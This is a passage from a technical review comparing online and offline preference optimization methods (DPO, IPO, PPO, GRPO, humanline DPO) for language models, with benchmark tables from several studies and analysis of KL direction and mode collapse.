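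But the arms differ in how the responses are labeled as well as where they come from. A separate, learned reward model labels the online pairs, so the main comparison can't separate the effect of sampling from the effect of that model.

### The same pairs in a different order

Online training uses more varied responses than a fixed dataset contains, because the policy keeps changing. To test whether this wider coverage explains the gap, Tang and colleagues saved every pair and its label from an online run. Training a new policy on the saved pairs in their original order reproduced the online run, apart from small numerical differences. They then shuffled the pairs and trained on them offline.

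Training on the shuffled pairs worked little better than training on the original offline data, even though the online policy had learned from exactly the same pairs. Chat Arena may be an exception, because the shuffled pairs came much closer to the online result there.

This is also evidence about the reward model, because the shuffled data included the preference model's labels for new responses, and on most of the datasets those labels weren't enough to close the gap. It also mattered when the policy saw them. In the online run, each batch came from the policy that was about to learn from it. After shuffling, the policy could start with pairs from the end of the run, which it would rarely have generated at that stage, and finish with pairs from the beginning.

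### Better responses or closer ones

Shuffling might also hurt training by leaving some of the weakest early responses until the end. If poor data quality were the problem, offline training should improve when a strong policy generates the responses. Tang and colleagues generated both responses in each pair with the final online policy and labelled the pairs with the golden model. Offline training on these pairs produced a policy only slightly better than the reference policy.

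The four-response example shows how this can happen, though this calculation isn't in the paper. Suppose the pairs come from a strong policy that never writes A, so they contain only B, C and D. If each response has its own logit, DPO trained to convergence from the reference policy ends with probabilities of about (0.640, 0.137, 0.149, 0.074). It gets the ratios among B, C and D exactly right, but A, the worst response and the one the trained policy writes most, becomes slightly more likely. The average reward rises from 0.55 to 0.58, compared with 1.21 for the target.

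Tang and colleagues say their result conflicts with the theory of offline IPO, which they read as predicting an improvement on the policy that generated the data. They suggest the theory fails because it assumes the data cover every possible response. The theory also predicts less than they imply. The optimum maximizes the win rate against the data minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference policy, so it can lose to a strong policy that is far from the reference.

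Closeness to the starting policy mattered more than quality. In a final set of experiments, Tang and colleagues paired responses from different stages of training:

- Pairs from the online policy after 800 and 4,000 steps did poorly, even though the two responses differed more in quality than two from the same policy would.
- Pairs with one response from the reference policy and one from the 800-step policy did better.
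- The original dataset did about as well as those mixed pairs, with the order depending on the task. Its responses resemble the reference policy's own, because the reference policy had been fine-tuned on them.

These experiments are the study's cleanest comparisons of data sources because every arm used offline training with the same loss, and the golden model labelled all the pairs. The results suggest that offline training can initially improve the policy when the pairs include responses the current policy generates.

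### Ranking responses is not the same as writing them

This study found that offline training produces policies that are better at judging responses but worse at generating them. The online arm's preference model was the most accurate at judging, reaching 70% to 90% on its training pairs. Offline policies reached about 60% to 70% when their implicit rewards were used to judge responses. The preference model was also the most accurate on pairs from the online run, though its accuracy fell as the policy moved away from the preference model's training data.

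The online policies wrote the best responses but judged fewer than half of the original pairs correctly. Among offline policies, accuracy had little relation to win rate, so improving an offline policy's accuracy is unlikely to make it write much better. The reward-model explanation is about the accuracy of the model that labels new responses, which Tang and colleagues didn't vary, so these results don't count against it.

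Their explanation is that online training never gives the policy a fixed set of pairs to learn. As soon as the policy improves on one batch, the next batch comes from a slightly different distribution. The policy keeps moving probability towards better responses without becoming good at ranking the pairs in any particular dataset.

Tang and colleagues also tracked the probability of the preferred responses in the original data. It fell in every experiment, and fell most in offline training, which is another case of likelihood displacement. They conclude that offline training improves the policy's own responses only indirectly.

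No policy, online or offline, ranked pairs of its own responses significantly better than chance. With Bradley-Terry preferences, a policy at the theoretical optimum would rank every pair correctly. So all the runs ended far from their optimum, and that far away, both the KL direction and the choice of samples can affect the result.

### Training on winners alone, and larger policies

To see whether the negative gradient caused the gap, Tang and colleagues switched to best-of-2, which fine-tunes only on the better response in each pair. Online training still beat offline training on summarization and helpfulness. The two differed little on Chat Arena, where offline training was slightly better at high KL.

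With this loss, however, the policy trained on shuffled online pairs did about as well as the online policy, within the range of KL that the training covered. The order of the data mattered much less without a negative gradient. One plausible reason is that a good response remains worth imitating no matter which policy generated it, whereas lowering the probability of a response that the policy no longer generates does little good and can shift probability to the wrong responses.

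Using larger policies narrowed the gap with online training but didn't close it. With policies of up to 11 billion parameters and the same preference model, training on shuffled online pairs came closer to online training on two of three tasks. Ordinary offline training caught up more slowly, and Tang and colleagues couldn't tell whether its gap would eventually level off. The study used older T5 models, and its largest policy is small by current standards, so its results at scale are suggestive at best.

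### What this means for the KL explanation

These experiments are good evidence that the source of the responses matters, but they don't show why, because training on fresh pairs also introduces the reverse-KL gradient derived earlier. Shuffling the online pairs removes both the fresh samples and that gradient, so the loss of either could explain the result.

With IPO, the target changes too. The formula that Tang and colleagues give for the offline optimum is

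$$\pi^*_\mu(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(P(y \text{ beats } \mu)/\beta\big)$$

where $\mu$ is the policy that wrote the data and $P(y \text{ beats } \mu)$ is the chance that $y$ beats one of its responses. Offline, $\mu$ stays fixed. Online, it is the current policy, so the standard rises as the policy improves. DPO with Bradley-Terry labels doesn't have this complication, because its target depends on the reward and not on who wrote the other response.

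In the best-of-2 experiment, fine-tuning on the shuffled winners matched online training even though it is a forward-KL method, so a reverse-KL fit was evidently not necessary for that result. But the fine-tuning loss has no KL penalty and a different optimum from DPO or IPO, so the experiment can't show which KL direction is better for fitting the RLHF target.

### How fresh the samples need to be

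Online versions of DPO had appeared before this study. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo and colleagues, 2024) is usually cited for the method, in which the current policy generates new responses and another model judges them. A later paper, *Humanline*, credits that paper and another 2024 study with closing much, but not all, of the gap to PPO.

Generating responses is slow, however, and Tang and colleagues found that slightly out-of-date ones work about as well. When they shuffled the online pairs a little, the results stayed about the same, and performance fell only after enough shuffling.

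In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with offline, semi-online and online DPO, varying how often they refreshed the copy of the policy that generates the responses. They also trained the model with GRPO, always on fresh samples.

For math problems, a program checked each answer against a known solution, and each preference pair contained one correct and one incorrect answer. For ordinary user requests from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, an existing reward model picked the best and worst responses. The table shows accuracy on two sets of math problems and scores on two chat benchmarks judged by GPT-4o.

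| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| DPO, refreshed every 100 steps | 58.9 | 39.3 | not reported | not reported |
| DPO, refreshed every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| DPO, refreshed every 5 steps | not reported | not reported | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
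| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

On math, refreshing the policy's copy every 100 steps worked about as well as refreshing it every step, and every refreshed version clearly beat offline DPO. On user requests, refreshing every 10 steps nearly matched online DPO on AlpacaEval but fell seven points short on Arena-Hard. With an older version of GPT-4 as the judge, the Arena-Hard gap shrank to 0.7 points (59.4 against 60.1). Refreshing every 100 steps was too unstable on this task with the settings Lanchantin and colleagues used.

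Online DPO and GRPO have very different losses, but their scores differed only slightly, and which one did better varied by benchmark. Switching from offline to online DPO made a much larger difference on user requests. On this evidence, the source of the samples matters more than the choice between these two losses.

In the math experiments, the same program checks answers in the offline and online runs, so the gap between them can't come from a learned reward model that generalizes better than a policy. However, online training also gets correctness labels for new answers. These labels add new information, which a learned reward model's labels don't, so the benefit of sampling might be smaller in RLHF.

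This experiment does not test freshness alone, for two reasons. Training on user requests used only 1,000 prompts and went through all of them about every 32 steps, for up to 1,500 steps. If the offline run reused one set of pairs, it also trained on far fewer different responses than the online run.

Lanchantin and colleagues also varied the reference policy, keeping it fixed in some runs and updating it in others along with the copy that generated responses. On math, online DPO with a fixed reference policy was prone to a collapse in response length, which was correlated with lower reward. So some of the benefit of online training may come from updating the reference policy.

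Their other experiments fit the view that fresh samples limit likelihood displacement. Adding a term that directly raises the probability of preferred responses didn't help, which they attribute to those responses not losing much probability anyway. Pairing every correct answer with every incorrect one to make fuller use of each batch didn't noticeably improve results either.

### Can fixed data match online data?

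Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) argue in *Humanline* that online samples aren't essential. They changed two details of the loss and found that offline data could then match online data on their main measure.

The humanline version of DPO makes two changes. First, the training code copies the current policy into the reference policy just before each update, so the reference is always one update behind instead of fixed as in ordinary DPO. Second, the loss clips the ratio of each token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the reference. If an update has made a token more than about 4.5 times as likely, or less than 0.22 times as likely, the token no longer affects the gradient.

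Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on instructions from UltraFeedback. They used the same reward model to label the offline and online pairs, and about the same amount of data in both arms. They also applied their changes to GRPO and to KTO, a method related to DPO that learns from responses marked individually as good or bad. Each cell in the table gives the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 adjusted for response length, followed by the unadjusted rate.

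| Model and loss | Offline | Offline, humanline | Online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, DPO | 18.1 / 16.1 | 24.8 / 20.2 | 25.0 / 23.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, KTO | 17.4 / 14.1 | 22.2 / 14.7 | 22.5 / 19.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, GRPO | 15.5 / 12.6 | 25.2 / 18.1 | 25.1 / 18.8 |
| Gemma-2-27B, DPO | 56.6 / 45.2 | 67.5 / 61.4 | 66.5 / 74.2 |

The humanline versions match online training in every row on the length-adjusted measure, and the paper uses these numbers to claim that the gap disappears. Adjusting for length is reasonable, since automated judges tend to favor long answers, but on the raw measure the humanline versions score lower than online training in every row, by 13 points for Gemma.

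The source of the offline data also matters. The Llama pairs in the table came from a separate copy of the starting model, so they were close to on-policy when training began. Llama did about as well when trained on pairs from Gemma-2-9B. But when Liu and colleagues trained Gemma-2-27B on responses from Llama-3-8B, the humanline version reached an adjusted win rate of only 56.3%, ten points below online training.

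They found that the likelihood of the responses under the starting model, measured by average log-probability per token, was a good predictor of whether offline data would work. The least likely quarter of the data gave significantly worse results than the rest. Tang and colleagues also found that offline pairs work best when they are close to the starting policy.

The paper's explanation comes from prospect theory, which describes how people tend to overestimate the chance of extreme outcomes and underestimate the chance of typical ones. Liu and colleagues treat the log-ratio of the trained policy to the reference policy as the outcome, and argue that training should sample responses according to how people perceive their probabilities. Online samples are closer to this perceived distribution than offline ones. Liu and colleagues also prove that the clipping in PPO and GRPO is a limiting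 case of a sampling rule that reproduces the perceptual bias.

Liu and colleagues did not measure what anyone perceives in their experiments, and they acknowledge that the theory may not extend from money to language models. The humanline changes also helped on math problems, where a program decides which answers are correct. A version of GRPO that generated new answers only every 64 steps did significantly worse than the online version, but with the humanline changes it matched the online version, and both solved 59.3% of test problems. A simpler explanation based on how the loss behaves during training would fit these results equally well.

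Most of the gain came from moving the reference policy, which changes DPO a great deal. If the reference policy is only one update behind, the implicit-reward gap stays small, so every pair keeps its starting weight of about 0.5 even after the policy has learned to rank it correctly. Nothing ties the policy to its starting point, and there is no longer a fixed target policy from which to measure KL in either direction. Liu and colleagues used the same $\beta$ in each version of a loss, so they didn't test whether weaker regularization alone would have helped ordinary offline DPO.

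Copying the policy into the reference after an update, and less often, worked much worse than copying it before an update. The online DPO runs also copied it late, each time the policy generated new responses, about every 32 steps. Similar copying wasn't enough to make offline data competitive, so the fresh responses probably contributed to the online result.

*Humanline* therefore weakens the claim that good results require on-policy samples. But it doesn't support the KL-direction explanation, because the method has no fixed target. It also leaves less to attribute to having a separate reward model, since the reward model's labels on old responses were enough to match online training on the adjusted measure.

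### Evidence from a 2026 model

Most of these experiments used small models or a single stage of training. The technical report for Apertus 1.5, a family of open models from a Swiss research collaboration, compares offline DPO, online DPO and combinations of the two in a full training pipeline, at 8 and 70 billion parameters (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026, *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners*). The table shows average scores for an intermediate 8-billion-parameter model, on the benchmarks the team used during development and on others it held out.

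| DPO training | Development benchmarks | Held-out benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.4 | 49.3 |
| Offline | 54.0 | 50.8 |
| Online | 54.6 | 52.0 |
| Offline, then online | 55.4 | 53.5 |
| Offline and online pairs in each step | 55.5 | 53.8 |

Online DPO beat offline DPO by only about a point, and combining them did better still. When the team repeated the comparison on four later checkpoints, online DPO did as well as the combination, so they used online DPO alone for the released 8-billion-parameter model.

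The order was different for the larger model. Starting from a checkpoint already trained with reinforcement learning, offline DPO reached an average of 56.1, compared with 55.6 for the mixture and 55.5 for online DPO, though these differences are small. In an earlier test on the previous generation's 70-billion-parameter model, online DPO with the smaller model's settings shortened responses from 280 to 160 tokens and lowered the coding score from 60.5 to 44.3. A lower learning rate and a larger $\beta$ prevented the decline, so the original settings caused at least part of it.

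This comparison changes more than where the samples come from. The offline loss divides $\beta$ by the length of the response, and the online loss doesn't. For a 250-token response, the offline $\beta$ of 25 becomes 0.1, which matches the online value, but it is smaller for longer responses and larger for shorter ones. The final recipe also uses different judges for the offline and online pairs.

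The responses differ in quality as well as source. The final offline dataset contains answers from 24 models with 0.5 billion to 675 billion parameters. For each prompt, a judge model picked the best and worst answers, so the preferred response often came from a much stronger model than the one in training. In online DPO, both responses come from the current policy. This difference in quality may explain why the two kinds of data worked well together at 8 billion parameters, and why the offline data was competitive despite being far from on-policy.

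It may also explain the final recipe for the 70-billion-parameter model, which runs offline DPO first and online DPO second. After reinforcement learning, the model wrote short responses, averaging 253 tokens, and Xu and colleagues found that online DPO alone made its answers short and brittle. Offline DPO raised the average to 501 tokens, so online training could then select from longer responses.

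## DPO and PPO compared on the same tasks

Several studies have trained the same model with DPO and with online reinforcement learning and compared the results. PPO usually did better in the 2024 studies, but later comparisons, most of which used GRPO, have had mixed results. These studies help measure the gap between the methods but are less useful for finding its cause, because replacing DPO with PPO changes the samples, the loss, the source of the labels, the amount of compute and the tuning all at once.

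### A theorem about unseen responses

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, argue for PPO, beginning with a theorem. Any policy that PPO could reach by fitting the best reward model to the same pairs and optimizing it perfectly also minimizes the DPO loss, because the policy's implicit reward is the one it was optimized for. According to the theorem, other policies that PPO could not reach this way also minimize the DPO loss.

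The proof of this last part uses three responses. The reference policy gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and never produces the third. The data contain one comparison, in which the first response beats the second, so the DPO loss is

$$\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi(y_2)}{\pi(y_1)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

The loss is at its minimum whenever the second response has zero probability, so the policy (0.1, 0, 0.9) minimizes it, even though 90% of that policy's output is a response that no annotator saw. PPO can't reach this policy because the reference policy gives the unseen response zero probability, and PPO's target multiplies that probability by a finite number.

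The example depends on that exact zero. A language model gives every response a nonzero probability, so the two sets are identical, as the equivalence result of Swamy and colleagues implies. If DPO favors unseen responses more than PPO does in practice, the reason must be that the two methods find different solutions among the many possible ones.

Xu and colleagues did find a difference of this kind when they trained small networks on a task with eight prompts and eight responses. The preference pairs covered only some of the responses, and DPO raised the probability of one uncovered response from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some uncovered responses, but PPO kept their probabilities low. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the KL penalty on the policy's own samples.

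### Safety and dialogue

Xu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on SafeRLHF, a dataset that labels responses for both helpfulness and safety. They treated the more helpful response as preferred if both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. Starting from the same fine-tuned model, PPO produced safe responses 99.5% of the time and DPO 55.4%. Fine-tuning first on the dataset's safe responses raised DPO's rate to 71.8%.

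Iterative DPO, which updates the reference policy in every round, did much better on safety, with a safety rate of 86.7% after one round and 99.9% after four. Its helpfulness score remained well below PPO's, at −2.96 against 1.69, on a scale where zero is the score of a previously released model.

The paper's benchmark table, in which offline DPO looks similarly unhelpful, compares the two methods after training on different sets of pairs. DPO used a dataset that excluded pairs in which both responses were safe or both were unsafe, while PPO used the full dataset. An appendix gives results for both methods on each version of the data.

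| Training pairs | DPO, helpfulness | DPO, safe (%) | PPO, helpfulness | PPO, safe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | −1.62 | 71.8 | 1.69 | 99.5 |
| No pairs of two unsafe responses | 2.46 | 80.8 | 5.88 | 92.6 |
| Only pairs of one safe and one unsafe response | −2.86 | 95.8 | −8.04 | 94.9 |

PPO was better on the full data, but on the most heavily filtered data DPO was more helpful and about equally safe. A model can learn only safety from those pairs, and Xu and colleagues report that the PPO model often refused to answer. The two methods probably started from different models here, since the DPO runs had the extra fine-tuning on safe responses and the PPO run in the first row did not.

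On Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, a reward model not used in training gave average scores of 0.532 to the fine-tuned model, 0.611 to DPO, 0.678 to iterative DPO and 0.718 to PPO. Iterative DPO closed about three-fifths of the gap between DPO and PPO. GPT-4 preferred PPO's response to DPO's on 42 of 100 prompts and DPO's on 30, with 28 ties, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

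On this dataset, PPO still scored 0.705 with no KL penalty, keeping most of its lead over DPO. Without the penalty there is no target policy to fit, so a reverse-KL fit can't have produced that lead.

### Code and the settings that mattered

The code experiments in the same paper used test cases instead of a learned reward model. PPO's reward depended on whether a program passed the tests, and iterative DPO used the tests to label preference pairs. The table shows how often CodeLlama-34B solved APPS benchmark problems within five attempts, with PPO's settings added one at a time.

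| Training | Introductory (%) | Interview (%) | Competition (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 38.6 | 10.1 | 3.9 |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2 | 9.3 | 3.7 |
| PPO, basic settings | 18.0 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| + advantage normalization | 38.1 | 11.4 | 4.6 |
| + large batches | 42.3 | 14.6 | 7.5 |
| + moving reference policy | 44.4 | 18.0 | 9.1 |

Advantage normalization rescales advantages, which measure how much better or worse each sample did than expected, to a common scale. The large batches contained 512 samples instead of 64. The moving reference policy gradually follows the trained one, which moves the target policy too, so the best version of PPO was not fitting the fixed target that DPO was designed to match.

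With its basic settings, PPO did much worse than iterative DPO and made the fine-tuned model worse. Testing only these settings would have led to the opposite conclusion about the two algorithms. Tuning mattered far less in dialogue, where the same changes raised PPO's score only from 0.706 to 0.718 and PPO beat iterative DPO even with basic settings.

On CodeContest, a harder set of problems, offline DPO solved no problems and wrote meaningless fragments of code. When each model could submit ten programs per problem, chosen from 1,000, iterative DPO solved 3.2% of the test problems, the fine-tuned model 15.2% and PPO 22.4%. Offline DPO was trained on pairs of correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, not on the model's own attempts.

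A separate reward model can't explain PPO's advantage on code, but differences other than fresh samples might. PPO trained for 16 epochs at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, while DPO trained for one epoch at $10^{-6}$ because it was already making the model worse. Xu and colleagues chose the best PPO checkpoint on validation problems and describe no such selection for DPO. When the model failed to write a correct program for an APPS problem, iterative DPO used the dataset's solution as the preferred response, so some of its training data was off-policy.

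DPO was also much more sensitive to the starting model. The 13-billion-parameter CodeLlama solved an average of 0.24% of APPS problems when DPO started from the pretrained model and 12.8% when it started from the fine-tuned one. With PPO, the averages were 13.8% and 15.1%.

### How much the algorithm contributes

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained Tülu 2 13B, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, with each algorithm on five preference datasets, and averaged its scores over six categories of benchmark. Their main result was that PPO outperformed DPO by an average of 0.7 points. PPO scored higher on all five datasets, by 0.1 to 1.2 points.

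They also varied the preference data, the reward model and the prompts that PPO uses to generate responses. The table shows how much each change moved the average score.

| Change | Effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Best instead of worst of 14 preference datasets, with DPO | +9.5 |
| UltraFeedback labels from averaged ratings of several qualities, not one overall rating, with DPO | +0.7 |
| PPO instead of DPO, average over five datasets | +0.7 |
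| PPO instead of DPO, UltraFeedback only | +1.2 |
| 70B instead of 13B reward model | +0.6 |
| Reward model trained on a mixture of datasets | −0.6 |
| More math and coding prompts for PPO | −0.3 |

Comparing the best of 14 datasets with the worst exaggerates the importance of data, since there are only two algorithms. A fairer measure is the improvement over the fine-tuned model. DPO on UltraFeedback, the best dataset, raised the average from 56.8 to 61.0, and PPO raised it to 62.2. Switching from DPO to PPO therefore accounts for a little over a fifth of the total 5.4-point gain.

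The differences in some categories were larger than the average difference. PPO was better by 2.9 points on coding, 2.3 on safety and 1.3 on reasoning, but 2.5 points worse on truthfulness. Nearly all of the safety advantage came from one dataset, Chatbot Arena, where DPO's safety score fell to 67.3 and PPO's to 79.4. On the other four datasets, their safety scores were within a point of each other. Ivison and colleagues suggest that PPO's reasoning gains may come from PPO-trained models writing out intermediate steps more often.

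With Llama 3 8B as the base model, PPO scored 64.9 and DPO 64.1. (A sentence in the paper says that DPO did better, but the table shows the reverse.)

Ivison and colleagues gave DPO and PPO the same labelled pairs and starting model, and tuned each in pilot experiments. But PPO also used a separate reward model, fresh responses and much more computation. DPO training took nine hours, while PPO took about three days after ten hours of training the reward model. Generating responses took up more than 95% of PPO's training time.

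The average difference is also close to the variation between runs. PPO on UltraFeedback scored 62.2 in the main comparison and 61.7 in an appendix that describes the same setup. The appendix also tested generating responses in batches eight times larger, so the policy trained on some responses from a slightly older version of itself. This lowered the score to 61.1. The drop fits the sampling explanation, but a difference of 0.6 from what appears to be a single run is weak evidence.

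Training the 13B reward model on more data raised its score on RewardBench, a test of how well reward models judge responses, from 61.0 to 79.8, but the policy trained with it got slightly worse. The 70B reward model was much better at choosing the best of 16 responses, but most of the policy's improvement was in math, where accuracy on GSM8K rose from 53% to 58%. A more accurate reward model therefore doesn't reliably produce a better policy. These results don't test whether having a separate reward model matters, because every PPO run had one.

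PPO can also learn from prompts that have no preference labels. With a 70B reward model and prompts from the GSM8K training set, it raised test accuracy from 46% to 62%. Offline DPO can't use such prompts without new labelled responses.

### Newer comparisons

The 2024 experiments mostly used models from the Llama 2 generation, and most online training has since moved to GRPO. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen 2.5 models with many algorithms in one codebase, using the same optimizer and learning-rate schedule. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 58.0% on GSM8K when trained with a version of GRPO and 49.1% when trained with DPO. Li estimates from this difference that online training adds about nine points.

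That estimate comes from one model size and one benchmark. At 0.5 billion parameters, DPO led 34.0% to 32.5%. On MATH, a harder benchmark, five methods scored within 0.54 points of each other at 1.5 billion parameters, with GRPO fourth. There were no online runs at 3 or 7 billion parameters. Li thinks the methods differ mainly on tasks that require a particular answer format, so part of GRPO's advantage on GSM8K may come from learning the format.

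Two other GRPO variants did worse than DPO at both model sizes. With the larger model they scored 39.6% and 5.2%, although those figures come from checkpoints after one epoch. None of the GRPO runs had a KL penalty, so they were not optimizing for DPO's target policy either.

The study also compared 20 offline losses over five seeds each. None, including one labelled EXO, beat ordinary DPO by a statistically significant margin. The EXO result would count against the claim that reversing the KL improves training on preference pairs, but Li describes this loss as "exponentiated gradient", which is not what EXO stands for, so it may not be the loss of Ji and colleagues. The test could also have missed sizeable effects, since the best variant's 4.1-point lead over DPO was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

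Other recent studies found DPO equal to or better than online training:

- *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) compared methods on small models across eight kinds of task. PPO's average score was higher than DPO's with SmolLM-3B (4.94 against 4.70) and lower with Llama-3.2-3B (6.23 against 6.45). Neither method moved either model far from its starting score, so there was little difference to explain.
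- In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), DPO reduced a toxicity score by 0.159 and GRPO by 0.020. DPO also improved emotional awareness almost three times as much. The datasets were the same size, but GRPO generates its own responses during training, so equal size doesn't mean that the methods learned from the same examples.
- *Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay* (2025) used iterative DPO with a method for reusing data. The resulting model did better on math than Simple-RL-Zero, a model trained with reinforcement learning from the same base, and needed only 8,000 preference pairs and two days on one GPU. Since data reuse was part of the method, this isn't a test of DPO alone.
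- *StatLLaMA* (2026), which trained a model for statistics, rejected GRPO as unstable and chose DPO. The best DPO run started from a different fine-tuned model than any of the GRPO runs did, so the starting model could explain its success.

Lanchantin and colleagues ran the best-matched recent comparison. Their online DPO and GRPO runs started from the same model, generated fresh responses and used the same source of rewards. Besides the close results already described, online DPO won 83.1% of AlpacaEval comparisons and GRPO won 75.2%, with an older GPT-4 as the judge. On AMC23, a small set of competition math problems, online DPO solved 32.9% and GRPO solved 33.6%. Online DPO seems to have no general disadvantage against GRPO when both have fresh samples and the same rewards.

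### Stable and moving targets

Benchmark scores reveal little about what happens during training. To study that, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Preference Optimization Doing, How and Why?*, trained Pythia-2.8B on UltraFeedback with DPO and PPO. They collected each finished model's responses to a separate set of prompts, then went back through training to check whether each step had moved the model toward those final responses. Their measure is the dot product of two gradients:

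$$\mathcal{G}_t = \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{final}}(\theta_t) \cdot \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(\theta_t)$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}$ is the training loss and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{final}}$ is the average negative log-likelihood of the final responses. If the value is positive, a small step on the training loss also makes the final responses more likely.

The measure stayed well above zero for DPO but slightly below zero for PPO. Wang and colleagues conclude that DPO has a stable target, like supervised learning, while PPO's targets change as it explores. This agrees with Tang and colleagues' explanation that online training never gives the policy a fixed set of pairs to learn. But a persistently negative value would mean that PPO was making its own final responses less likely, which can't fully explain how it came to produce them. The measure uses only the raw gradient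 at intervals of 400 steps, so it may miss the changes that produced those responses.

They also measured separately the effects of raising and lowering response probabilities. Early in DPO training, raising the probability of preferred responses moved the model toward its final responses, and lowering that of rejected ones worked against this. These effects began to change around step 3,500 and were reversed after about step 5,500. Throughout PPO training, raising the probability of responses with above-average scores moved the model toward its final responses. Lowering that of the others moved it away, which they interpret as exploration.

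Removing whichever part of the gradient worked against the final responses made DPO training worse or less stable. DPO's win rate was lower when Wang and colleagues removed the negative gradient for the first 3,000 steps or the positive gradient after step 6,000. Gradually shifting the emphasis from raising the probability of preferred responses to lowering that of rejected ones improved some runs, but others deteriorated late in training as the negative gradient became dominant.

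Sample weights also play different roles in the two losses. DPO gives the most weight to pairs that the policy ranks wrongly or only narrowly right, but these pairs didn't consistently contribute most to the final responses. Wang and colleagues therefore regard the weight as a guard against overfitting more than as a reward signal. PPO weights each token by the size of its advantage, which is its estimated value relative to what was expected. The third of tokens with the largest weights mostly had negative advantages, and removing them lowered the win rate. Removing the middle third made training unstable. Modestly reducing the weight of either group sometimes helped.

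These ablations support Tajwar and colleagues' view that both methods benefit from a negative gradient. They don't show why PPO and DPO produce different policies, since DPO applies that gradient to responses already in its dataset, while PPO applies it to responses sampled during training.

### Attributing a win to a cause

Ivison and colleagues gave DPO and PPO the same amount of labelled data, which is a fair comparison for a developer with a fixed annotation budget. For a developer with a fixed computing budget, a comparison at equal compute is fairer, because they could run DPO several times in the time PPO takes and use the extra runs to try other datasets. In Ivison and colleagues' experiments, changing the dataset made a larger difference than switching algorithms. We can't tell from either comparison which part of PPO helps.

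Changing the loss separately from the samples gives better evidence. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which an offline version of PPO, with static data and a fixed reference policy, performed about as well as offline DPO. In Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, online DPO and GRPO had similar scores. Together, these results suggest that the loss matters less than whether training is online, though they come from different models and tasks rather than a single controlled experiment. EXO is a partial exception, since it beat PPO in Ji and colleagues' experiments without training on its own new responses.

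Even a controlled version of that experiment would not separate the three explanations, because moving DPO online changes the labels and the KL gradient as well as the samples.

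## Does the direction of the KL decide how many modes survive?

If DPO is mode-covering and PPO is mode-seeking, as Ji and colleagues argue, then DPO models should produce a wider variety of good answers. That prediction assumes that fitting with the reverse KL leaves few modes (separate groups of high-probability responses) and that fitting with the forward KL leaves many. GX-Chen and colleagues agree that direction matters when a policy is too simple to match its target, as when a single-peaked curve has to fit two peaks. But when they fitted a flexible distribution, with an adjustable probability for every outcome, both directions reproduced all the peaks. A policy that flexible keeps as many modes as its target has, so the next thing to examine is the target. (The four-response calculations in this section don't come from the papers.)

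### What the target policy keeps

With the usual reverse-KL regularizer, the relative probability of any two responses under the target is

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

When two responses have equal rewards, $\beta$ doesn't affect their relative probability under the target. In the four-response example, C and D both have a reward of 2, so the target keeps their 2 to 1 ratio from the reference policy. Lowering $\beta$ moves probability from A and B to C and D without changing that ratio. Equal rewards are normal in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where every correct answer typically scores 1. A correct answer that is a thousand times rarer than another under the reference policy is still a thousand times rarer under the target.

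When rewards are unequal, the relative likelihood of the modes depends strongly on $\beta$. If D's reward rises to 2.5, D is 0.82 times as likely as C when $\beta$ is 1 and 74 times as likely when $\beta$ is 0.1. The two are equally likely when $\beta$ is about 0.72. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this kind of prediction on a toy problem with two good modes, a common one with a reward of 0.75 and a rarer one with a reward of 1. The formula gives a switch in preference at a $\beta$ of about 0.132, and the trained policy switched between 0.15 and 0.10.

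With D's reward at 2.5 and $\beta$ at 0.1, the target gives D 98.7% of the probability. The target has collapsed, so a policy that matches it exactly collapses too, whichever direction of KL the training minimizes. GX-Chen and colleagues calculate that with $\beta$ at 0.001, which they describe as common, a reward lead of only 0.1 makes one of two initially equally likely responses about $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other. A learned reward model rarely gives two equally good answers exactly the same score, so its errors could decide which one survives.

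A reverse-KL method can also keep several modes. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyzes a case with two Gaussian peaks. The reward is positive wherever the reference policy gives less probability than the desired mixture of both peaks, and negative wherever it gives more. The optimum of the usual RLHF objective is then exactly that mixture.

In one setting, the reverse KL may even preserve more than the forward KL. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), describes a model that has one mode for its old knowledge and another for a new task. Supervised fine-tuning, a forward-KL method, pulls probability away from the old mode to cover the new data, while reinforcement learning can move the new mode without changing the old one. But the two methods have different targets here, so the direction of the KL isn't the only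 difference.

### A forward-KL regularizer

GX-Chen and colleagues also work out what happens when the penalty is $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, which has the reference policy first. If the reference policy gives some probability to a response with the highest reward, the optimum is

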